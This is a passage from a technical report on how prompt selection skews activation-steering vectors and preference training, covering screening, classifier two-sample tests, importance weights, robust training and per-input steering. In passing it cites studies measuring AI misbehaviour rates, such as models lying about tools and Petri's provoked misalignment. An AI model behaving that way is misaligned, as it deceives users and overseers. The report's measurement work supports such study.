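### A screen that requires steering to work

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others. They built difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours, such as refusing, asking for clarification and using analogies. They steered three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on 96 test prompts. A judge model scored each answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the tested behaviour pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points.

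The test prompts came from six sets, including ambiguous requests, coding and borderline-harmful requests. Each set had to pass a screen before the main experiment. On the set's prompts, steering a behaviour had to change that behaviour's score at least 1.5 times as much as it changed the score for any other behaviour.

The first requirement excludes prompts on which the intended effect couldn't appear. For example, a request for a pancake recipe can't be used to test whether a vector makes a model refuse less, because the model would answer it anyway. But the requirement also favours prompts on which steering works, so the intended effects are probably larger on these sets than on ordinary requests.

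For side effects, the direction of the bias is harder to predict. The second requirement rejects sets on which side effects are large compared with the intended effect, which could make side effects look too small. But Ong and colleagues wrote the prompts to give many behaviours a chance to appear, which could make side effects look more common than they would be in real use.

They also screened the vectors. A vector counted as working only if it moved its target behaviour significantly in the right direction on at least one set and never significantly in the wrong direction on any. Depending on the model, vectors for 47 to 52 of the 67 behaviours passed. This screening makes sense in a study of side effects, but it removes vectors that work on some kinds of prompt and backfire on others.

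Ong and colleagues report that they fixed the list of behaviours in advance and measured side effects even on the behaviours they could not steer. They picked the 96 prompts at even intervals from larger sets before generating any answers, and they never consulted the final side effects when writing or choosing prompts. In a small control, random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007 points. Two separate halves of the prompts gave similar side effects, with rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. The side effects are therefore unlikely to be noise, and the researchers are unlikely to have tuned the prompts to produce them. However, both halves had passed the screen, so their agreement can't show how common side effects are on other prompts.

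### Records and random draws

An audit starts with a record of where the candidate prompts came from, what each filter required and how many prompts it removed. Developers also need to keep the rejected prompts so they can compare them with the accepted ones.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) documented their prompt selection more fully than is usual for a dataset about unexpected model behaviour. WildChat supplied 91.3% of their pool, and the rest came from datasets with tools or system messages. They dropped prompts shorter than 400 or longer than 8,000 characters, and kept at most five prompts with the same first 100 characters. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, balancing the dataset and applying three quality filters reduced 4,433 test items to 1,294. They also released the unfiltered items, and repeating their analysis on these gave the same conclusions.

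The developer can next compare the selected set with random draws of the same size from the pool, as Bodin and colleagues did for refusal. The developer builds a vector from each draw using the same method and tests all the vectors on the same prompts. With 19 random draws, the selected set would rank last of the 20 sets only one time in 20 if selection made no difference. In preference training, each draw needs its own training run, so a developer may be able to run only two or three.

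This comparison can't reveal a gap between the pool and deployment, because the random draws share it.

### A classifier that tells the sets apart

To compare training prompts with deployment prompts, a developer can train a classifier to distinguish them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure:

1. Take equal numbers of prompts from the two sources and label each with its source.
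2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with what chance would give.

If both sources have the same mix of prompts, the classifier's accuracy on $n$ test prompts is approximately normal with mean $1/2$ and variance $1/(4n)$. With 400 test prompts the standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 54% is significant at the 5% level. In the example with two types of prompt, the best classifier would assign all type A prompts to the training set and all type B prompts to deployment, and be right 85% of the time.

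Small differences are easy to miss. If the classifier's true accuracy is $1/2 + \varepsilon$, the probability of a significant result at the 5% level is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n} - 0.82}{\sqrt{1/4 - \varepsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For a true accuracy of 55%, this gives 64% with 400 test prompts and 94% with 1,000. In simulations, Rosenblatt, Benjamini and Gilron (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, found that tests based on accuracy detect differences less often than standard multivariate tests. Accuracy near 50% is therefore weak reassurance.

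High accuracy doesn't prove harm either. A classifier might be right 99% of the time because every training prompt ends with two lettered answers, which may or may not affect the vector. To find out whether a difference matters, the developer can sort the training prompts by how likely the classifier thinks each is to come from deployment. If the average activation difference is the same across this range, the mismatch does not shift the mean, as long as the training set contains every kind of prompt found in deployment. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also suggest looking at the examples that the classifier labels most confidently, which show where the two sources differ. The developer can also use the classifier's estimates to compute importance weights that correct a skew.

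### Effects by type of prompt

Since averages can hide prompts on which steering backfires, the audit should report the average effect for each type of prompt, the number of prompts of that type, and the share on which steering backfired. The types might be topics, formats, lengths or the features the classifier relied on. In the example at the start of this section, the results by type would be +1.5 and −0.5, showing that steering backfires on one type even if the developer doesn't yet know the deployment mix. Developers who know their mix can use the same figures to calculate the average effect for it.

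Each type needs enough prompts, though, to tell real differences from noise. Ong and colleagues used 16 prompts per set. On Gemma 3 4B, side effects measured within single sets had a correlation of 0.66 between two halves of the data. After they subtracted each side effect's average over the six sets, the correlation fell to 0.28, so most of the apparent differences between sets were noise.

Noise also inflates the share of prompts on which steering seems to have the opposite effect. Suppose steering has a true effect of 0.2 on every prompt, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.2. The effect will then appear reversed on about 16% of prompts. If the developer measures each prompt twice with fresh responses, it will appear reversed both times on only about 2.5%.

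### A random sample of real use

The final step is to test on a random sample of real requests. Williams and colleagues' method of regenerating the last response works for this. To test a steering vector, the developer would generate one response with the vector and one without.

The method has limits even with plenty of data. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, partly by replaying conversations from the time of GPT-5.2. On average, their predictions were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, and the worst was 21 times too low. The predictions were better than that assumption for most behaviours whose rates changed substantially.

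Most of the largest errors were traced to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Recent traffic can therefore be a reasonable substitute for next month's, at least for a general chatbot.

Detecting rare failures requires a very large sample. If a failure happens once in 1,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

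### How much do user prompts change?

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat to study how well a model trained on one set of users' prompts performs on another set. They took the first prompt and response from 479,000 English conversations and divided them three ways: into 12 consecutive periods, into eight groups of users by how early they joined and how often they wrote, and into nine places such as Tokyo, Paris and California. Pairing each training source with a different test source gave 192 combinations.

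Three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters were fine-tuned to imitate the responses in WildChat, a simpler method than preference training. For each combination, GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a second model trained on prompts from the test source. In the comparisons over time, the second model's training data extended through the test period. The table also gives MAUVE, which measures how much two collections of text overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Random draws from WildChat scored 0.96.

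| What changed | Combinations | MAUVE | Lost to rival | Beat rival | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Seegmiller and Preum summarise this as a 73% average loss. This is the share of comparisons lost, not the size of the drop in quality, since a model could lose nearly every comparison by a small margin.

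Training on older prompts did only slight harm, which tended to grow with the gap in time. Training on prompts from a different user group or place did much more harm. The measured overlap doesn't explain these larger losses, because the user groups overlapped more than the time periods did. Better training responses in some groups can't explain them either, since every pair of groups was tested in both directions.

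One possible cause is repetition. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent prompts built from a template, so a rival trained on the same users' prompts may have seen near-copies of the test prompts, even though the two sets shared no prompts. Keeping all of a user's prompts on one side of the split would test this. Until someone runs that test, the result for time is the safer guide to how much an ordinary change in prompts matters.

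### What public logs and usage studies can tell a developer

Outside researchers rarely have access to private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat can substitute for it. They had five OpenAI models write new final responses to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of failure with the rates in real ChatGPT traffic. For three recent models, the estimates were off by a factor of about 3 on average. Across all five models, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 11. Since some failures were thousands of times more common than others, the estimates are accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but not to detect whether a failure's rate has doubled.

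For the six categories closest to agentic work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the other categories. WildChat has few agentic conversations. Its conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and about two-thirds of those sampled had at most two user messages.

The choice of prompts seems to affect models' failure rates more than their ranking. Sheahan and Carroll ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found any misaligned behaviour in their responses to WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models also had published scores from Petri, a tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and ranking them by those scores gave almost the same order (a correlation of 0.973). They caution that both methods may mostly reflect a model's general quality.

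Consent and privacy rules also affect which prompts a dataset includes. WildChat's users agreed to the release of their chats, so sensitive requests may be under-represented. Williams and colleagues had private data, but only from users who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and the coding agent Codex. Even data from a developer's own logs can therefore miss much of its agent traffic.

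Published usage studies, such as the ones on ChatGPT and Claude described earlier, give the shares of different topics or tasks but not the prompts. A developer can use them to notice that a training set has far too much programming, but not to train a classifier or test a model. The shares are also averages over a whole product. A company that uses a model to answer questions about its own software will receive a different mix of requests, so even a few hundred of its own, collected with permission, would probably be a better guide.

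### Finding unexpected behaviour by editing prompts

The audit steps so far measure only behaviours that someone has thought to check. CHIVE, the system that Karvonen and colleagues used to build their dataset, looks for behaviours that nobody specified in advance. The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers to each version, and proposes an explanation for the behaviour. Another model counts how often the behaviour occurs in each set of answers, using a yes-or-no question fixed before the edits. A judge then scores how well the experiments support the explanation.

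In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b` and left the rest of the code alone, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

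Unlike the classifier test, such edits can show which difference between training prompts and real ones affects the behaviour. If training prompts are both longer and more polite, for example, a developer can change length and politeness separately. A developer could also run CHIVE on the same real prompts with and without a steering vector, though Karvonen and colleagues studied only unsteered models. They found that three tools for interpreting a model's activations did not help another model predict which edits would change the behaviour, compared with reading the conversation alone.

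A CHIVE run on 4,714 prompts costs about $3,300 and yields 1,700 to 2,000 explained behaviours. These counts don't measure how often odd behaviour occurs in use, because CHIVE ignores anything that appears in fewer than 30% of answers, and what counts as unexpected depends on the investigator's judgement. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations to be partly wrong or to miss important causes, so they rely on the measured effect of each prompt edit, which anyone with access to the model can check by rerunning the edited prompt.

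## Can reweighting or other methods correct the skew?

A developer who finds a skew can collect better prompts, but that takes time and may need users' permission. Reweighting the selected prompts, so that some count more than others, is easier. This works well for an average such as a steering vector, provided that the set contains every kind of prompt users send. In preference training, the result also depends on how flexible the model is and how long training lasts.

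### Restoring the deployment mix

Let $p(x)$ be the share of deployment prompts that are of kind $x$, and $q(x)$ the share of the training set. The importance weight is $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. Averaging the activation differences $d(x)$ over the training set with these weights gives

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,d(x) = \sum_x p(x)\,d(x)$$

which is the deployment mean. The shares $q(x)$ cancel as long as none of them is zero where $p(x)$ is positive. The same step works for a loss. If the developer multiplies each pair's term in the DPO loss by the weight of its prompt, the expected loss equals the loss on the deployment mix.

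In the example with two types of prompt, the weights are $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$ for type A and $0.9/0.2 = 4.5$ for type B. Of 100 selected prompts, 80 are type A and 20 are type B. After weighting, type A counts as 10 prompts and type B as 90. The learned vector moves from (0.84, 0.20) to (0.28, 0.90), which equals the deployment mean.

Weights can also correct a test. In that example, weighting the held-out prompts changes the average steering effect from +1.1 to $0.1 \times 1.5 + 0.9 \times (-0.5) = -0.3$, which is the effect in deployment.

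### Estimating the weights

If the candidate pool has the same mix of prompts as deployment and the developer knows what share of each type the filter keeps, the weight for a type is the share of all prompts kept divided by the share of that type kept. Kimura and Hino give this form in their survey. The example filter kept 9% of all prompts, 72% of type A and 2% of type B, so the weights are again $9/72 = 0.125$ for type A and $9/2 = 4.5$ for type B.

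Usually the developer has only two collections of prompts, one from training and one from deployment. A classifier that tells them apart, like the one used to detect a skew, also supplies the weights. Suppose it learns from equal numbers of each and gives prompt $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from deployment. By Bayes' rule, an accurate classifier satisfies

$$c(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = w(x)$$

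Each training prompt's weight is the odds, $c/(1-c)$. If the two collections differ in size, the weight is the odds multiplied by the number of training prompts and divided by the number of deployment prompts. In the example, $c$ is 0.11 for type A and 0.82 for type B, and the odds are 0.125 and 4.5.

Reweighting needs more accurate probabilities from the classifier than detecting a skew does. A probability of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and 0.99 gives 99, so an error of 0.01 can roughly double a prompt's influence. The classifier also has to score prompts it did not learn from, because a classifier that has memorised the training prompts will give them all odds near zero.

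Reweighting also fails when the classifier can perfectly separate training prompts from deployment prompts. If every training prompt ends with two lettered answers and no deployment prompt does, the correct weight for every training prompt is zero. The developer can instead give the classifier only features that seem likely to affect the behaviour, such as topic and length. The weights will then correct the mix of topics and lengths, but not any effect of the answer format.

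Kimura and Hino describe methods that estimate the ratio without a classifier, for instance by choosing weights that make the average features of the training data match those of the deployment data. Accuracy falls sharply when the two datasets are very different. One remedy is to create a chain of intermediate datasets between them, estimate the ratio between each neighboring pair, and multiply the results.

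### The price in effective sample size

Weighting makes an average noisier because it relies on fewer prompts. If the activation differences of individual prompts have variance $s^2$ around the mean for their type, the variance of a weighted average is $s^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. With $n$ equal weights it is $s^2/n$. A weighted set is therefore as precise as an equally weighted set of size

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

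which is the effective sample size. For 80 weights of 0.125 and 20 weights of 4.5, it is $100^2/406.25$, or about 25. The developer paid for 100 prompts and gets the precision of 25. Throwing away type A prompts until the proportions were right would leave about 22, so the surplus prompts contribute very little either way.

A compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 and 1. Taking square roots changes the weights to about 0.35 and 2.12, which gives type A 40% of the total weight and type B 60%. The resulting vector is (0.52, 0.60). Its cosine with the deployment mean is about 0.92, compared with 0.51 for the unweighted vector. The effective sample size is 50.

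Whether full weights or their square roots are better depends on how much individual prompts vary. In Braun's datasets, individual activation differences ranged from about two to more than four times the length of their mean. In the example, ratios of two and four correspond to variances $s^2$ of about 2.5 and 13.2. The table gives the expected squared distance from the deployment mean, which is the squared bias plus $s^2/n_{\text{eff}}$.

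| Weights | Vector, without noise | Effective sample size | Error if prompts vary little | Error if prompts vary a lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.84, 0.20) | 100 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Square roots | (0.52, 0.60) | 50 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Full | (0.28, 0.90) | 25 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Square-root weights do better only in the noisier case. With 1,000 prompts in the same proportions, full weights would do better in both cases, because a larger set reduces the noise but not the bias.

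In practice, a developer doesn't know the best power. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, fit a linear model once for each of several powers, then average the fits, using the data to decide how much each one counts. They prove that when a linear model can't represent the true relationship, this does about as well in large samples as the best average of those fits. When a linear model can represent it, the method ends up close to no weighting. The method needs inputs from deployment but not their labels.

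Capping the largest weights is simpler. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that, for the family of models they study, the fit can approach its target faster with a well-chosen cap than with the exact weights.

### What weights cannot repair

Reweighting only changes how much each example in the set counts, so it can't replace kinds of prompt that the filter removed completely. It also can't correct for a factor that affected which prompts were kept but wasn't recorded. In the earlier example, where keeping long conversations favoured experts, an expert and a beginner who typed the same question would get the same weight, so a model trained on the weighted set would still learn to answer as if an expert had asked.

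Wrong labels can do more damage after weighting. If 2 of the 20 type B pairs in a preference dataset have the wrong label, those 2 pairs make up 2% of the unweighted set and 9% of the weighted one.

A developer who has kept records can sometimes reverse selection on the label itself. In the earlier example, a developer kept a pair only when two judges agreed, which turned a 70% preference into an apparent 84%. That rule keeps 70% of the pairs where the first judge chose response 1 and 30% of those where the judge chose response 2. Weighting the kept pairs by the inverse of those rates brings the preference back to 70%, but a classifier that reads only prompts could not find these weights because they depend on the label.

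### Weighting the prompts behind a steering vector

No published study appears to have weighted prompts by how common they are in deployment when deriving a steering vector. The standard method, as Akar describes it, averages all the pairs equally. Where studies in this area do use weights, they use them for other purposes.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds one of its vectors from the main directions in which activation differences vary between prompts, and weights each direction by how much of the variation it explains. This favours whatever differs between prompts. In the two-type example, the leading direction would run from one type to the other. Im and Li likewise object to using the leading direction of variation as a steering vector, because it need not be the direction that the prompts share.

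*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) comes closer to correcting the skew. It measures each activation relative to the mean of the concept means, so every concept influences that reference point equally, regardless of how many prompts it has. This balances the concepts but does not change the mix of prompts within each one.

A robust average could make the skew worse. *Steering Awareness* (2025) lists the geometric median among its ways of building a vector, because outliers affect it less than they affect the mean. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation differences. For the filtered set in the example, it is (1, 0), since more than half of the differences lie there. The prompts most typical of deployment would be outliers and have no effect on the vector.

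Importance weights would be easy to test. A developer who has stored the activation differences can recompute the average in seconds, then steer with the weighted and unweighted vectors on a random sample of deployment prompts. The weighted vector would be closer to the deployment mean, but the developer would need such a test to find out whether it steers better.

### Do weights matter in deep networks?

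Reweighting the data may have no lasting effect in preference training, because preference training changes a deep network. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They weighted the loss on the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs classified more test images as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data, the weighting no longer had any clear relation to how the networks classified the images.

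By then, networks trained with different weightings agreed on 82% of the test images on average, while networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed on 78%. The first figure compares majority votes of nine networks each, which removes some randomness, but the weighting affected predictions no more than the random starting point did.

The form of the loss explains why. When a network classifies an example correctly with a wide margin $m$, the loss is about $e^{-m}$. A weight $w$ makes this $we^{-m} = e^{-(m - \log w)}$, so a weight of 256 has the same effect as narrowing the margin by about 5.5. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. When the margins reach the hundreds, a difference of 5.5 hardly matters. A penalty on large parameters limits this growth, and in the experiments it restored part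 of the weights' effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, does not limit the growth and did not restore any of the effect.

DPO uses the same kind of loss, so the effect of weights could fade there too if training continued until the model ranked every pair correctly by a wide margin, but developers usually stop long before that. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases, which normally takes three or four passes over the data. The most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle. Weights would probably still have an effect in a preference run of ordinary length, though its size would depend on when training stopped.

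Removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the networks came to favour the other, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest deleting examples instead of weighting them when the training set is large enough. Under this suggestion, a developer with far too many programming questions and a long training run ahead would drop some of them instead of giving them small weights.

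These experiments weighted classes, which are the answers the networks had to give, but prompt selection changes the mix of inputs. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) tested both kinds of change. When it repeated the cat and dog experiment, the effect of weighting again faded, after about 230 passes through the training data. For the change in inputs, networks had to separate animals from vehicles after training on a different ratio of cats to dogs or cars to trucks. Networks trained with weighting, without weighting and with no shift each got about 50.3% of new images right, roughly what guessing would give. Vo attributes this to the variety within each group. Since even the networks trained without a shift did no better than guessing, the result is little evidence about whether weighting works.

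Shimodaira's result implies that, in theory, a model with plenty of data needs weights only if it can't express the true relation between inputs and outputs. Gogolashvili and colleagues point out that most results showing that flexible models do well without weights assume the model can express this relation. A method that fits only smooth functions, for example, can't reproduce a sudden jump, such as when changing one word in a prompt reverses the right answer.

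### When the bias helps

Rules that choose each new prompt in the light of earlier ones need a different correction. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive one for a developer who picks $M$ examples from a pool of $N$, one at a time and without replacement. Ordinary importance weights are wrong here because an example that has already been picked can't be picked again. Let $q_m$ be the probability that the rule gave to its $m$-th pick, among the $N-m+1$ examples still available. The corrected estimate of the loss on the whole pool is

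$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m \mathcal{L}_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the loss on the $m$-th pick. If every available example was equally likely, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. Suppose the developer picks 1,000 examples from 10,000. If the first pick was twice as likely as a random choice would make it, its weight is about 0.55. If it was a tenth as likely, its weight is about 9.1. When $M$ reaches $N$, every weight becomes 1, because the developer has labelled the whole pool and there is nothing to correct.

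The formula requires every remaining example to have a positive probability of being selected. Das et al. and Lin et al. always select the highest-scoring prompt, so every other prompt has probability zero. Farquhar et al. suggest turning the scores into probabilities, or selecting an example at random some of the time. If a rule still never selects some examples in the pool, the estimate is too low by exactly those examples' contribution.

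The correction helped linear regression come close to the best possible fit with few labels. It slightly harmed neural networks that classified handwritten digits, raising their loss on new images and lowering their accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two opposing biases. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, which makes the training loss too low, while active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes it too high. In the digit experiments the two biases were similar in size and partly cancelled, so correcting for the selection removed the bias that had been partly offsetting the overfitting. Linear regression had hardly any overfitting to offset.

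They recommend the correction when the model is unlikely to overfit and the data are very unbalanced. They also expect it to be useful in most cases, and to have little downside, when testing a finished model, because overfitting to the training set no longer matters at that point. A difference-of-means vector, like linear regression, is unlikely to overfit because it cannot fit individual prompts. It is less clear whether the correction would help in preference training of a large model. The networks in these experiments had about 80,000 parameters, and nobody knows whether the biases would cancel in a model with several billion parameters that sees each pair once or twice.

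### A correction for responses

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a five-step method that does use importance weights on preference data, but to correct a different shift. A reward model learns from responses that the original language model generated. As reinforcement learning changes the language model, its responses become less like the ones the reward model learned from, and the reward model's scores become less accurate.

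1. Train a reward model on preference pairs written by the original model.
2. Use it to train the language model on 100,000 sampled responses.
3. Weight each original pair by how much more likely the new model is than the original to write its two responses.
4. Retrain the reward model on the weighted pairs, without collecting new responses or labels.
5. Continue training the language model, and penalise its departure from its latest version instead of from the original.

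Steps 3 to 5 can then repeat. The weight in step 3 is

$$w = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The prompt distribution $P(x)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the method corrects for changes in the responses but not for prompt selection. To correct for both, a developer would have to multiply $w$ by the importance weight of the prompt, which would lower the effective sample size further.

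Tests on summarising Reddit posts used a large reward model in place of human judges. With Pythia 1B, a small language model, ordinary reinforcement learning produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. The corrected method reached 71.4% after one retraining of the reward model and 73.6% after two. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. Gains on chatbot instructions were only about 3 points.

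The weights may account for little of this gain. The probability of a response is a product over all its tokens, so the raw weights are extreme. Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a billion into 1.02. In a single run of each variant with Pythia 1B, ordinary training scored 59.6%, changing only the reference point of the penalty scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. The new reference point alone accounts for most of the gain. None of the comparisons includes a reward model retrained with equal weights, which would separate the effect of weighting from that of retraining.

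### Mixing in random prompts

A developer who is still choosing prompts can fill part of each set with prompts drawn at random from deployment. If these make up a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the set, every kind of prompt is at least $\varepsilon$ times as common in training as in deployment, apart from sampling error, so no importance weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$.

Suppose 20 of the 100 prompts in the two-type example are random and the filter supplies the other 80. The set now has, on average, 66 prompts of type A and 34 of type B. The largest weight falls from 4.5 to 2.6, and the effective sample size rises from 25 to 42. Weights are still needed, because without them the squared distance from the deployment mean falls only from 0.80 to 0.51.

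Adding random prompts helps most when the filter drops type B completely. Reweighting alone cannot correct the skew then, but the mixed set still recovers the deployment mean, with an effective sample size of about 22. That is barely more than the 20 random prompts would give alone, so the 80 filtered prompts add almost nothing to this estimate. They are worth including only if they provide information that an average over deployment would miss.

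In preference training, including a share of randomly drawn prompts is useful even without weights. A kind of request that makes up 1% of use would appear about 200 times in 20,000 random pairs, which gives some evidence about requests that a strict filter might remove entirely. The prompts have to be drawn from real use, because random draws from the candidate pool avoid the filter's bias but keep any bias in the pool.

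### Training for the worst mix

Weighting requires an estimate of the deployment mix. Distributionally robust training requires only a range of mixes, and looks for the parameters $\theta$ that do best in the worst of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P \,\|\, P_0) \le \rho} \; E_P[\text{loss}(\theta)]$$

Here $P_0$ is the training mix, $D$ measures the distance between two mixes, and the radius $\rho$ is the largest distance considered between the deployment mix and the training mix. If $D$ is the KL divergence, each example's weight in the worst mix grows exponentially with its loss, so training concentrates on high-loss examples.

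In the two-type example, the KL distance from the training mix to the deployment mix is about 1.15. A range of mixes with that radius runs from all type A to 90% type B. The best vector for the worst case in that range is halfway between the two types, at (0.6, 0.5), and any radius above about 0.22 gives the same vector. Its average squared distance from the activation differences is 0.41 under every mix. In deployment, that distance is 0.95 for the unweighted vector and 0.15 for the deployment mean. The worst-case vector is therefore less accurate than the deployment mean, but the developer can find it without knowing the deployment mix.

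*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies the idea to preference training with three measures of distance. Sahu and Wells report that their method beat ordinary training and earlier robust methods on mixtures of preferences absent from training, in tests on emotional tone, on several objectives at once, and on helpfulness and harmlessness. Much of this concerns changes in what people prefer, so it is only indirect evidence about changes in what they ask.

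Methods based on the KL distance can't cover kinds of prompt that are missing from the training set, because the distance is infinite for any mix that contains them. Methods based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one mix into another, can cover new prompts that resemble old ones. Any method that concentrates on high losses can give too much weight to mislabeled pairs, since these tend to have high losses however well the model has learned.

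### A different vector for each prompt

The skew in a steering vector arises because one vector has to serve every prompt. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, remove that restriction for LLaVA 1.5, a model that takes images as well as text. For each training input, they append two contrasting completions suited to it and subtract the model's activations on one from its activations on the other. A request for help with a crime gets a pair about refusing, and a request for financial advice gets a pair about consulting an expert. They then train a small network to predict the resulting vector from the model's activations at the end of the user's request. Once trained, the network predicts a vector for each new request without needing completions.

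If such a network could tell the two types apart in the running example, it would learn (1, 0) for type A and (0.2, 1) for type B, and the 80% to 20% mix would not matter. Preference training has the same advantage over a fixed vector, but the network needs only a small fraction of the compute.

Parekh and colleagues tested steering on MMSafetyBench, a set of 1,531 risky requests made through images. The share of responses that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe, averaged over a range of thresholds, was 0.276 without steering, 0.161 with the mean of the individual vectors and 0.082 with vectors predicted for each input. A fixed vector built only from the completions about refusing reached 0.089, so nearly all of the safety improvement was possible without adapting to the input. Prediction helped more with the second behaviour, referring users to an expert. On legal, financial and health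 questions, the model did this in 39.5% of cases with predicted vectors and 27.6% with that fixed vector.

The case for adapting is stronger on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if an object is present in a picture. The right contrast there depends on the object. Mean steering slightly lowered accuracy on all three parts of the test. On the part about common objects, accuracy fell from 80.2% to 78.4% with mean steering but rose to 83.8% with predicted vectors.

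For the safety experiment, the researchers split one dataset at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the test requests resembled the training requests. The results show that a single vector can be too rigid, but they don't show how the network behaves on requests unlike its training set. It could do worse than a fixed vector on those requests, because it has to produce a vector even for kinds of request that the selection rule excluded, and nothing in its training determines what those vectors should be.
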